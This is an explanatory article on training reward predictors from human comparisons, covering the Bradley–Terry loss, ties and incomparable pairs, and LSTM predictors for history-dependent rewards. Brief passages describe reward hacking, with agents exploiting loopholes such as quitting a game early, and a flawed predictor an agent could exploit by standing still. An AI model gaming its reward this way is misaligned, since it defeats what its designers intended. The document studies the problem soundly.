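# Reward predictors built on an LSTM and trained on human comparisons: design, label errors and abstentions

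## How human comparisons become a reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as high a score, or reward, as it can. Ordinarily a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward. A reward predictor is a neural network that produces it instead, after learning from human judgements. People compare examples of the agent's behaviour and mark which ones are better, and training adjusts the network until its scores fit their answers. Researchers call this approach preference-based reinforcement learning or, more broadly, reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that two groups introduced the approach independently in 2011. Much later work builds on the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human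 Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017).

Robots still learn from human comparisons in 2026. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used them to train a robot arm to fold shorts, plate toast and set a table. Anthropic, which develops language models, lists "preference selection" as one of the jobs of its paid workers in a system card of September 2026. People do not supply all comparisons, however. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assembled pairs of complete runs by tool-using agents for training and testing reward models; a panel of language models labelled the pairs, and two people checked a sample. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) generated the preference labels for its general-purpose robot reward model without extra human annotation.

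### Tasks without a written reward

A written rule works well for some tasks, such as Atari games, which already keep score. It is harder to write one for a robot that has to scramble an egg, the example Christiano and colleagues start from. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what function of camera images and joint angles would identify a well-scrambled egg. Kaufmann and colleagues give household robots and cars in busy city traffic as further examples.

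The obvious fixes also have problems. If the agent earns a reward only for final success, it may succeed too rarely to learn anything. A designer can add smaller rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies success, but then the agent may collect those and never finish the task. This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly by exploiting a loophole in the reward rule. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that quit a game early because the remaining rewards were negative.

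Demonstrations are another way round the problem, provided that somebody can do the task. A backflip by a one-legged simulated robot is hard to demonstrate, but most people could recognise one, which is all a comparison requires. A person could also score the agent's every move directly, but deep reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so scoring it all would take too much human time. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores.

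### The loop

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image or a set of joint angles, and takes an action. The sequence of observations and actions in an episode is a trajectory, and a short stretch of a trajectory is a segment. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its actions. A reward is a number attached to a step. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward along a trajectory, often with later rewards weighted somewhat less.

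Christiano and colleagues took away the environment's own reward and put a predicted one in its place, written r̂(o, a) for an observation o and an action a. Three processes then run side by side, none of them waiting for the others:

1. The agent acts. Its policy produces trajectories, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the sum of the predicted rewards.
2. People compare. The system cuts pairs of segments from those trajectories and shows them as video clips, and a person marks the better one.
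3. Training refits the predictor to the comparisons collected so far, and the agent receives its rewards from the updated predictor.

OpenAI released an open-source version, RL-Teacher, which splits the work in the same way between a reward predictor, an example agent and a web page where people give their answers.

The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Many of these comparisons were oracle labels, which a program computes from a known reward function. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as oracle labels to equally efficient, except on one task where they did clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to favour a robot that stood upright. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so these ratios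 are rough. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons produced substantial learning in most cases, but the agent did not get past the first level of Qbert. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. The researchers made those comparisons themselves and had no written reward to measure the result against.

Comparisons need to be collected throughout training because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, and comparisons of its early behaviour cover only part of what it will later do. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their oracle labels at the start of training, the agent in the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence.

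### From an answer to a loss

A label is a pair of numbers (μ₁, μ₂) that add up to one. It is (1, 0) if the person prefers the first segment, (0, 1) if they prefer the second, and (0.5, 0.5) if they judge the two equally good.

Fitting a reward to such labels requires some link between rewards and answers. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Let S₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over the first segment and S₂ the sum over the second. The score gap is Δ = S₁ − S₂, and the model assumes that a person prefers the first segment with probability

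P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as the gap grows. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to estimate who will win from the difference between two players' ratings.

This assumption implies that people err most often when two segments are nearly equal in value, and hardly ever when their values are far apart. It also implies that only a segment's total value matters, so a person should not care whether the good part comes early or late. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this second point and say that discounting within the segment would have been a reasonable alternative.

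The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the predicted probability fits the label:

L = −μ₁ ln P − μ₂ ln(1 − P).

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 over the first segment and 1 over the second. The gap is 1, so P = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. If the person preferred the first segment, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. Training searches for the network weights that minimize the total loss over all comparisons, which is the same as maximizing the probability of the observed answers. Reward models for language models commonly use this loss too, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but they usually give one score to a whole piece of text, while the robot version adds up scores for single steps.

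The formula uses only the two sums, so the network can compute the reward for each step in any way. The robotics predictor of Christiano and colleagues took only the current observation and action as input, which makes it memoryless, or "Markovian". *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still describes that design as the standard one. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues suggest using a recurrent network when the reward depends on the whole sequence of observations, and an LSTM is one type of recurrent network.

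### How one answer changes the rewards

Training needs to know which way to move the score gap, and how strongly. The slope of the logistic function is dP/dΔ = P(1 − P). Differentiating the loss therefore gives −μ₁(1 − P) from its first term and μ₂P from its second. Since μ₁ and μ₂ add up to one, the total is

dL/dΔ = P − μ₁,

or the predicted probability minus the label. Gradient descent moves the gap in the opposite direction. For the pair with sums of 2 and 1, the possible labels give these values:

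| Answer | Label | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First segment better | (1, 0) | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| Second segment better | (0, 1) | 1.313 | +0.731 |
| Tie | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.813 | +0.231 |

A person's answer that agrees with the predictor widens the gap a little, while one that contradicts it narrows the gap, here 2.7 times as strongly. The larger change is helpful if the predictor is wrong, but harmful if the person is mistaken.

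For a tie, the gradient vanishes when the gap is zero. For a decisive label, one that marks one segment as better, it never quite vanishes, because P approaches one without reaching it. If everybody prefers the same segment of a pair, training therefore keeps pushing the two sums apart until something else stops it, such as other comparisons or a penalty on large weights. When people disagree, the fitted reward difference settles at a size that depends on how often they do. If 73.1% of people prefer the first segment and the rest prefer the second, their gradients cancel at P = 0.731, which corresponds to a gap of 1.

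Because S₁ is a sum, the gradient is also the same for every predicted reward in the first segment, P − μ₁, and each one in the second segment receives its negative. Atari clips in the 2017 experiments were 25 steps long, and a single comparison doesn't show which of those steps decided the answer. The predictor can only learn this from many pairs in which the decisive event appears alongside different events. It does not always succeed. Torne and colleagues trained a model on overall human preferences for table-setting, and in the example run they plotted, the predicted reward spiked near the end, where the robot had completed no major part of the task.

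### What the comparisons leave open

Comparisons between segments of equal length can, at best, determine the rewards only up to an additive constant. If 3 is added to the predicted reward of every step, the sums for two 25-step segments both rise by 75, so the difference between them, the predicted probability and the loss stay the same. With segments of 25 and 20 steps, the same change would shift the difference by 15, so the comparisons would provide some information about the constant.

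Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons of trajectory fragments determine the reward of every transition that can occur, if people answer exactly as a Bradley–Terry model predicts. But pairs of equal-length video clips don't allow the very flexible comparisons the proof assumes, which include comparing a single step with an empty trajectory.

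Christiano and colleagues fixed the free constant by shifting the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero. If all episodes have the same length, the constant doesn't affect which policy is best. It does matter when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, because a positive constant rewards it for prolonging the episode and a negative one favors ending it early. They had removed variable-length episodes from their experiments because the end of an episode can reveal what the task is, and this also avoided the problem with the constant.

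Skalse and colleagues show that answers with Bradley–Terry errors contain information about the sizes of reward differences, while error-free answers contain only their order. A labeller who makes this kind of error is therefore more informative than a perfect one, at least with unlimited data. An oracle that always picks the segment with the larger true sum makes no errors, so its answers would stay the same if every reward were doubled. Christiano and colleagues treated the scale of the rewards as arbitrary and rescaled the predictions to a fixed standard deviation. How closely real people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model is an empirical question, and Skalse and colleagues doubt that such assumptions hold exactly.

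### Better, worse, tie, incomparable

The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" if both looked about the same, or "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate.

A choice of left or right may be wrong. An accidental choice and a considered one can both be recorded as (1, 0), and the loss treats them identically.

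A tie can mean that the two segments are equal in value, or that the difference is too small to notice in a second and a half of video. In both cases, the label (0.5, 0.5) pushes the gap between their predicted rewards towards zero. Ties can be frequent in Atari games where points are rare, because both segments often earn nothing and the oracle then labels them a tie. Christiano and colleagues considered such ties informative so long as they were not too common.

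Two segments are incomparable when neither is better but they are not equally good. Torne and colleagues describe such a pair from the toast task. In one run the robot picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and in the other it uses the spatula properly but drops the toast. Declining to choose between them does not mean rating them equal, so (0.5, 0.5) would misstate the person's answer, and no other pair of numbers would be more accurate. *RENEW* (2026) codes a tie as 0.5 and *PrefO2O* (2026) codes it as −1, but neither has a code for an incomparable pair. Christiano and colleagues left "can't tell" pairs out of the database, which is harmless only if the pairs that people decline to judge have nothing in common that the reward should reflect.

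## How an LSTM scores a trajectory step by step

Suppose an agent moves through a building with a key, a corridor and a treasure, and the treasure has value only if the agent has already picked up the key. An annotator compares two four-step segments. In segment A, the agent visits the key, the corridor, the treasure and the treasure again. In segment B, it visits the same states in reverse order. The annotator prefers A because in B the agent reaches the key too late to use it.

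A memoryless predictor cannot learn this preference. If it assigns rewards k to the key, c to the corridor and t to the treasure, both segments add up to k + c + 2t, so the score gap is always zero. The predicted probability stays at 0.5 and the loss at −ln 0.5 = 0.693, however long training continues. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is −0.5, which would normally widen the gap, but the treasure steps in A raise t exactly as much as those in B lower it, and the same is true of k and c.

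Neither a larger network nor more pairs like this one would help. Comparisons with other segments might still move t towards some average of the treasure's value with the key and without it. An agent trained on that average could go straight to the treasure without fetching the key.

The problem can also be solved without learned memory. In the example, the predictor sees only the agent's current location. Christiano and colleagues gave their Atari predictor the last four observations, and a window of four steps would be enough to tell A from B. In a longer corridor, however, the key would drop out of the window. A designer could instead add a "has the key" entry to the observation so that a memoryless predictor works, but the designer would have to know in advance which past events matter.

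*RLAF* (2025) starts from an automaton, a hand-written list of a task's stages with rules for moving between them. The automaton generates preferences, for instance from the number of subtasks the agent has completed and its distance from the next one. *RLAF* then fits a history-dependent reward to these preferences. This suits tasks whose stages somebody can write down, but it would be harder for a gymnastics routine, where judges can score the whole display but would struggle to define where each manoeuvre starts and ends.

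Most researchers have kept the memoryless design, and Kaufmann and colleagues list only a few exceptions in work on human feedback. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), Early, Bewley and colleagues dropped the memoryless assumption and trained LSTMs to score trajectories in which rewards depend on earlier events. The gymnastics example comes from their paper.

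### A memory with one cell

The smallest memory that solves the key problem is a single number m. It starts at 0, switches to 1 when the agent visits the key, and stays at 1. The predictor gives a reward of 1 for a step at the treasure if m is 1, and 0 for every other step.

| Step | Segment A | m | Reward | Segment B | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key | 1 | 0 | Treasure | 0 | 0 |
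| 2 | Corridor | 1 | 0 | Treasure | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Treasure | 1 | 1 | Corridor | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Treasure | 1 | 1 | Key | 1 | 0 |

The scores are now 2 and 0. Under the same Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 2 gives the annotator's choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.881, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127.

In general, the reward at step t becomes a function of the state s, the action a and a memory h:

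r_t = R(s_t, a_t, h_t), where h_t = δ(h_{t−1}, s_t, a_t).

The function δ updates the memory after each step. Training has to find both R and δ without labels for what the memory should contain.

The memory may represent a fact about the world that the observation omits, such as possession of the key, but Early and colleagues are more interested in facts about the person giving the judgement. The owner of a household robot may rate the same dinner differently depending on how the day has gone. People looking back on an experience also tend to give extra weight to its best or worst moment and to its end, so a holidaymaker's rating is unlikely to be a simple sum of how good each day was. A predictor with memory could in principle learn this bias, but it is then unclear whether an agent should plan holidays to maximise the biased rating or the quality of the days themselves. Early and colleagues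 leave that question to others.

Their formulation covers only tasks in which the memory can affect the reward but not what happens next in the environment. If the key also opened a door, the agent's movements would depend on the key, and the formulation would no longer apply.

### The gates of an LSTM

An LSTM has many cells like the one in the example, but it learns what each should store from its training data instead of having a designer choose. It reads a trajectory one step at a time and carries two vectors forward. The cell state c is the memory, and the hidden state h is the portion of it that the rest of the network can use. The equations below follow *LSTM*, a reference page for the widely used software library PyTorch, except that they have one bias vector where PyTorch has two. The input at step t is x_t.

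| Quantity | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f) | How much of each old cell value to keep |
| Input gate | i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i) | How much of each new value to store |
| Candidate | g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t−1} + b_g) | The new values, each between −1 and 1 |
| Output gate | o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o) | How much of each cell to expose |
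| Cell state | c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t | What remains of the old memory plus what is new |
| Hidden state | h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t) | The exposed part of the memory |

Here σ is again the logistic function, so every gate value lies between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means that two vectors are multiplied entry by entry. Training adjusts the matrices W and U and the biases b, which are the same at every step. c and h start at zero unless the user supplies other values.

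An LSTM with one cell can solve the key problem. Suppose the forget gate and the candidate stay close to 1 throughout. The input gate is close to 1 at the key, the output gate is close to 1 at the treasure, and each is close to 0 at all other steps. In segment A the cell state rises to 1 at the first step and stays there. The output gate keeps it out of the hidden state until the agent reaches the treasure, where h = tanh(1) = 0.762. Multiplying h by 1.313 gives the rewards 0, 0, 1, 1. In segment B the output gate is open for the first two steps, but the cell state is still 0. The gate has closed by the time the agent reaches the key and the cell state rises to 1, so all four rewards are 0.

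The cell-state equation also explains why an LSTM can connect events that are far apart. To learn that the key matters, training has to trace an error at the treasure back to the step where the agent picked up the key. Along the direct path through the cell state, each step multiplies this error signal by the forget gate. After 100 steps, 37% of the signal remains if the gate stays at 0.99, but less than 0.003% remains if it stays at 0.9. A plain recurrent network lacks this path, so the signal usually fades faster. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM in the 1990s to solve this problem.

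An LSTM needs extra parameters for its memory. With 20 inputs and 64 hidden units, the forget gate needs a 64 × 20 matrix for the input, a 64 × 64 matrix for the previous hidden state and 64 biases, or 1,280 + 4,096 + 64 = 5,440 parameters. The input gate, the candidate and the output gate each need the same number, which makes 21,760 in total. A memoryless layer with the same inputs and units has 1,344. PyTorch's LSTM has 22,016 because the library stores a second set of 256 biases. A comment in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.rnn* explains that the second set is for compatibility with other software and that the standard definition needs only one. The number of parameters does not depend on the length of the trajectory.

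### Three ways to read out a reward

An LSTM produces a hidden state at each step, and another network, called the head, turns hidden states into rewards. Early and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. They used ideas from multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which each training label applies to a whole bag of items rather than to the individual items. Here the trajectory is the bag, its steps are the items, and the label is the return, or total reward. In each design, an ordinary network first converts the current observation into a feature vector, z_t, which is the input to the LSTM.

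- The final-score LSTM ("Embedding Space LSTM" in the paper) passes only the last hidden state to the head, which outputs one number for the whole trajectory: G = H(h_T).
- The step-reward LSTM ("Instance Space LSTM") passes every hidden state to the head, which outputs a reward for each step, and the return is their sum: r_t = H(h_t) and G = Σ r_t.
- The skip-connection LSTM ("CSC Instance Space LSTM") also sums step rewards, but its head receives the current features alongside the hidden state: r_t = H(h_t, z_t).

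The baseline was a memoryless network with r_t = H(z_t). The researchers did not use Transformers, another type of sequence network, because that architecture has no direct equivalent of a memory passed from step to step.

The final-score LSTM doesn't output the step rewards that an agent needs. To recover them, Early and colleagues fed the hidden state at every step into the head and treated each output g_t as the return so far. The reward for step t is then r_t = g_t − g_{t−1}, with g₀ = 0. These rewards always add up to the final prediction because the intermediate outputs cancel.

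For the same reason, training does nothing to make the intermediate outputs sensible. Suppose segment A has a true return of 2. If the head's four outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 2, subtraction gives the correct rewards 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the outputs are 5, −3, 4 and 2, subtraction gives 5, −8, 7 and −2. The final output is 2 in both cases, so the loss is the same. A head trained only on final hidden states can therefore predict returns well and still produce very poor step rewards.

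Subtraction works better if training covers the earlier outputs too. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, used differences between an LSTM's return predictions to spread a late reward over the steps that led to it, and they specify that the network must try to predict the whole return at every step. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, writes out a loss that does this:

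L = (g_T − G)² + λ · (average over all steps of (g_t − G)²).

The first term is the error of the final prediction. The second penalizes errors after every earlier step, and Selvakumar gave it a weight of λ = 0.5. The task was to decide whether a watch is worth repairing, and the outcome came 50 steps after the decision. The LSTM method took 3,327 episodes on average to converge. Selvakumar's own method, which uses statistical tests to identify the parts of the state the agent controls, took 1,532.

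Even with this loss, the network learns to forecast the final return, so subtracting consecutive forecasts assigns reward to the steps where the forecast changes. If most agents that pick up the key go on to reach the treasure, much of the reward will go to picking up the key. That may well help an agent learn, but it does not reproduce a rule that gives reward only at the treasure.

The step-reward LSTM avoids subtraction because its step rewards are part of the calculation that training adjusts. Without a skip connection, its hidden state has to encode both what happened earlier and where the agent is now. The skip connection supplies the current features directly, so the hidden state can be used to represent the past.

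### The experiment with computed returns

In this experiment, an oracle labeled each segment with its true return, so the labels were not human comparisons. In the key example, the label would be 2 for segment A and 0 for segment B, whereas an annotator would only have answered that A is better. Training minimized the squared difference between the predicted and true returns. A memoryless network has to predict the same return for both segments, so its best prediction is 1, which is off by 1 each time.

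Early and colleagues built five tasks in which the observation leaves out something the reward depends on. In the first four, the agent moves around a square for 100 steps and the predictor receives only the agent's two coordinates. The fifth adapts Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which a craft has to land on a pad.

| Task | Reward | What the predictor has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | −1 per step in the treasure zone up to step 50, +1 after that | How much time has passed |
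| Moving | +1 per step in a treasure zone that slides left and right | Where the zone is and which way it is moving |
| Key | +1 per step in the treasure zone, but only after a visit to the key zone | Whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | Up to +1 per step in the treasure zone, depending on the charge | How long the agent has spent charging |
| Lunar Lander | Mainly +1 per step on the pad for 50 steps, then +1 per step hovering above it | How long the craft has been on the pad |

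For each task in the square, the researchers generated 5,000 trajectories by moving the agent at random, and they limited the number with each kind of outcome so that rare outcomes were represented. Random actions would almost never land a spacecraft and take off again, so for Lunar Lander they used 9,762 trajectories of up to 500 steps from agents trained on the true reward. These datasets provide far more information than a few hundred human comparisons.

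The hidden states had two dimensions. Early and colleagues knew that two numbers were enough to store what each task required, and a state of that size is easy to plot. Someone working with a real annotator whose preference is unknown wouldn't know how many dimensions were enough. The small state also kept the LSTMs close in size to the memoryless network, so their better performance did not come from being bigger. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the memoryless network for the tasks in the square had about 4,900 parameters, the step-reward LSTM about 4,250 and the skip-connection LSTM about 5,300.

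The next table gives the mean squared error on trajectories held back from training. Each figure is the average of ten training runs, except for Lunar Lander, where it is the average of the best five of ten.

| Error in | Predictor | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Memoryless | 130.8 | 22.24 | 7.764 | 7.783 | 2.297 |
| Return | Final-score LSTM | 3.151 | 13.04 | 0.360 | 0.689 | 0.416 |
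| Return | Step-reward LSTM | 7.313 | 11.13 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 1.223 |
| Return | Skip-connection LSTM | 0.605 | 5.307 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.501 |
| Step reward | Memoryless | 0.217 | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 7.484 |
| Step reward | Final-score LSTM | 101.8 | 3.033 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 120.2 |
| Step reward | Step-reward LSTM | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 9.336 |
| Step reward | Skip-connection LSTM | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 7.365 |

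The Lunar Lander column cannot be compared with the others because its rewards were divided by 100 before training and its step-reward errors are in units of 10⁻⁵.

On the Key task, the return error fell from 7.764 for the memoryless network to 0.391 for the skip-connection LSTM. In points of return, the typical error fell from about 2.8 to 0.6, and a good trajectory earns about 90. The error in step rewards fell from 0.011 to 0.001. The final-score LSTM had a slightly lower return error, 0.360, but its step rewards were hardly more accurate than the memoryless network's.

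The final-score LSTM's results on Timer are much worse. The true rewards there are −1, 0 or +1, so a predictor that always predicted 0 would have a squared error of at most 1. The LSTM's squared error averaged 101.8 over ten runs, although its return predictions were good. The standard error of that average is 60, which suggests that a few runs had very large errors and the rest did better. The hidden state in Timer should also look very different at step 20 and at step 100, and the head had only been trained on step 100.

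Including step rewards in the training calculation was not enough by itself to make them accurate. On Timer and Moving, the step-reward LSTM predicted returns far better than the memoryless network, but its step rewards were no more accurate. Many different sets of step rewards add up to the same return, so a network can fit the returns without finding the right step rewards. Because the labels concern only returns, checking a predictor against them can miss errors in the step rewards the agent will learn from. The skip-connection LSTM had the lowest step-reward error on all five tasks, though on Lunar Lander its lead over the memoryless network was well within the margin of error.

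The Lunar Lander results also look better than they otherwise would because Early and colleagues dropped the worse half of the runs. Some runs of every LSTM design got stuck at a return error of about 2.1. The stuck networks tended to predict negative rewards for some steps, although the true rewards in this task are never negative, and inflated positive rewards for others, so the total was roughly right. The researchers had already changed the last layer of the head to discourage negative outputs, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They chose which runs to keep by step-reward error, which a user without the true reward could not measure, but the return error would have revealed most of the failures.

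Three smaller tests, each using 5,000 sequences of 10 to 20 items, help to rule out other explanations. In the first, every item showed a value and the position of a switch, and the value counted only if the switch was on. This requires no memory, and all four networks predicted the totals well. In the second, the items showed presses of the switch instead of its position, so the network had to keep track of whether it was on. The memoryless network's error on the totals rose from 0.030 to 3.337, while that of the skip-connection LSTM rose from below 0.001 to 0.140. The last test replaced the switch with a dial that could take any value, and again only the memoryless network failed badly. It therefore failed only in the tests where earlier items mattered.

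### Agents trained on the predicted rewards

Early and colleagues then trained new agents on the rewards from each LSTM and used the oracle to score the agents' behaviour. At every step, the agent received the LSTM's hidden state and its ordinary observation. The agent needs the hidden state for the same reason the predictor needs a memory. If it saw only its location, it couldn't tell whether to head for the key or the treasure. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) states the general principle for reward machines, which are automata that track the history a reward depends on. If the machine's state captures all of that history, adding it to the observation makes the problem memoryless again.

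Two comparison groups of agents learned from the true reward, but only one also received the true hidden information, such as whether the agent had the key. The agents without it did poorly even though their rewards were exactly right, because a correct reward is not enough if the agent cannot observe what the reward depends on.

Among the agents with learned rewards, those using the skip-connection LSTM performed best. They came closest to the agents given the true reward and the true hidden information, and outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander. These results are medians over repeated runs, each with 400 training episodes in the square or 800 on Lunar Lander.

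In Lunar Lander, agents using any of the three LSTMs eventually learned to stay on the pad for the full 49 points available, although those using the final-score LSTM took much longer. In the second stage, taking off and hovering, the points for hovering peaked at around 200 with the skip-connection LSTM, while agents using the other two almost never earned any.

Plots of the predicted reward suggest why an imperfect copy of a reward could train better agents than the original. The oracle gives the same reward anywhere in the hovering zone, but the skip-connection LSTM gave more for the upper half, where a craft that drifts downwards has further to fall before it leaves the zone. It also gave small penalties near the edges of the screen, where the episode ends early, and some reward along the way up from the pad. These differences from the oracle are all errors. They happened to guide the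 agent towards the goal, but there is no reason to expect errors to help like this in general.

The slow learning with the final-score LSTM fits a theorem by Arjona-Medina and colleagues. They proved that moving reward between steps leaves the best policies unchanged if each episode's total stays the same. Badly placed rewards should then do no lasting harm to an agent that values all steps equally and has unlimited time to learn. Placement did matter for the agents in this experiment, which had a fixed number of episodes and discounted later rewards by 1% per step, so that a reward 100 steps away counted for only 37% of its value.

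### What the hidden states encoded

Each hidden state consisted of two numbers, so Early and colleagues could plot it as a point and watch it move during a trajectory. The plots show the LSTMs at their best because they come from the most accurate run of each design.

The skip-connection LSTM arranged the points by the information that the task had hidden. On Timer, they lay along a curve in order of time and were more spread out around step 50, where the treasure changes from a penalty to a reward. The predicted reward made that change over two steps instead of one. On Moving, the points also reflected the zone's direction of travel. On Lunar Lander, they fell into separate groups for fewer and more than 50 steps on the pad, and on Charger, a point's position showed the charge level. The other two designs separated the groups less clearly.

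On the Key task, the points formed one group for trajectories before the key and another for trajectories after it. Each group was also divided by the agent's horizontal position, which reflects its two possible starting places. The reward does not depend on where the agent starts, so this part of the memory was unnecessary.

The researchers also wrote trajectories by hand to test the LSTM's memory, and most gave the expected result. When the agent fetched the key and then went to the treasure, the point jumped from one group to the other at the key. When the agent crossed the treasure zone first, the point moved to the region for "in the treasure zone, no key" and jumped to the other group only after the agent fetched the key.

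The predictor failed on one trajectory, in which the agent went to the treasure without the key and stayed there until the end. The oracle gives this trajectory zero reward. While the agent waited there, the hidden state drifted from the region for "no key" into the region for "key", as if the agent had picked it up. Gates that never close completely could cause this drift. If the forget gate is at 1 and an input gate lets through 0.01 at every step, a cell that should stay at 0 will reach 0.9 after 90 steps.

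Early and colleagues suspect the training data. They had made sure that half of the trajectories reached the treasure after collecting the key, but had set no quota for trajectories that reached it without the key. Random movement rarely keeps an agent in one place, so the training data probably contained very few long stays at the treasure without the key. In that data, time at the treasure and possession of the key went together. The average errors on the Key task don't reveal this fault, because the test trajectories came from the same source as the training data, but an agent seeking reward could find it by standing still.

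## Fitting the LSTM to comparisons and giving its reward to the agent

Early and colleagues trained their LSTMs on computed returns, but the same networks can learn from comparisons if the loss changes. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) made this change in *Preference Transformer*. They rebuilt the skip-connection LSTM, doubled its hidden dimensions and fitted it to their own judgements of video clips, each 100 steps or three seconds long.

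### One round of training

Training repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw a batch of labelled pairs from the database.
2. Set the LSTM's hidden state and cell state to their starting values, usually zero, and run it over the first segment of each pair. This gives a predicted reward for every step.
3. Set both states back to their starting values and run the same LSTM, with the same weights, over the second segment.
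4. Add up the step rewards in each segment to get S₁ and S₂.
5. Compute P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂))) and the cross-entropy loss.
6. Pass the gradient back. Each reward in the first segment receives P − μ₁ and each reward in the second receives the negative of that. From each reward, the gradient continues backwards through the hidden and cell states to all earlier steps of the segment.
7. Add up the gradient for each weight over all steps and pairs, and adjust the weights.

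Step 6, called backpropagation through time, distinguishes the LSTM from a memoryless predictor. Adjusting the LSTM's reward at step 80 can change how its gates operate at steps 1 to 79, as well as how the network processes the observation and action at step 80. In a memoryless network, it can change only the processing at step 80.

In the key example, suppose the network stores a value m when the agent visits the key, and then gives a reward of w × m for each step at the treasure. Segment A scores 2wm and segment B scores 0. If the annotator prefers A, the gradient is 2m(P − 1) for w and 2w(P − 1) for m. With w and m both at 0.1, P is 0.505 and both gradients are −0.099, so training raises both values. The memoryless predictor's gradient on this pair was exactly zero. If w and m both started at zero, their gradients would also be zero, which is one reason to start a network from random weights.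 Learning can also be slow at first because each gradient is proportional to the other value.

### Padding and unequal lengths

A batch is normally a rectangular block of numbers, so a program has to extend shorter segments with dummy steps, known as padding. An LSTM still produces rewards for these steps, even if their inputs are all zero, because of its biases and the memory it carries. If it gives 0.1 to each of five dummy steps, the segment's total is 0.5 too high. A mask prevents this by multiplying the reward by 1 for a real step and by 0 for a dummy step before the rewards are added up. The padding also has to come at the end, because padding at the front would alter the memory before the first real step, and masking the rewards would not undo that.

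Early and colleagues avoided padding by processing one trajectory at a time. Kim and colleagues did not need it because all their segments were the same length.

A mask does not help when the segments' real lengths differ. Suppose the predictor gives every step a reward of 0.1, whatever happens. A 25-step segment scores 2.5 and a 20-step segment scores 2.0, so the gap is 0.5 and the predicted probability of preferring the longer one is 0.62. If people prefer segments in which the robot finishes sooner, and those segments are shorter, a reward of −0.1 for every step will fit many of their answers without the network learning anything about what the robot did.

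Dividing each score by the segment's length cancels the constant, but it makes an event count for less in a longer segment. An event worth 1 would add 0.05 to the average of a 20-step segment and only 0.04 to that of a 25-step one. Cutting all segments to the same length is simpler, and Christiano and colleagues did this within each task.

### The memory at the start of a segment

Most segments start partway through an episode. A 100-step segment cut at random from a 1,000-step episode has 901 possible starting points, and only one is the start of the episode. At the other 900, the LSTM starts with an empty memory, whereas it would already have processed earlier steps if it had been running since the episode began.

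As a result, training never covers the states that build up over a long run. A cell with the slow leak described earlier, 0.01 per step, holds 0.25 after a 25-step segment, which may hardly affect the rewards. After 1,000 steps it holds 10. Since tanh(10) is almost exactly 1, the memory then looks full, which no comparison of 25-step segments would reveal.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) traces a similar failure in other recurrent networks to states not covered in training. The remedy was to start most training sequences from the final state of a different sequence, and 10% from zero. This took 100 extra training steps, about 0.02% of the original training budget. The tests included the Mamba and GLA architectures but not LSTMs. In a reward predictor, a state taken from another sequence could also contain false information, such as a record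 of a key that this agent never picked up.

The main options differ in how much history the predictor uses and what it costs to compute. The table assumes 100-step training segments.

| Method | History behind the reward at step 300 | Main problem | LSTM steps per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset only when an episode starts | All 300 steps | Training never covered such long runs | 1 |
| Reset every 100 steps | Steps 201 to 300 | At step 301 the history is gone | 1 |
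| Sliding window | Steps 201 to 300 | Older events drop out | 100 |
| Warm up the state in training, reset only when an episode starts | All 300 steps | The annotator may not have seen the warm-up steps | 1 |

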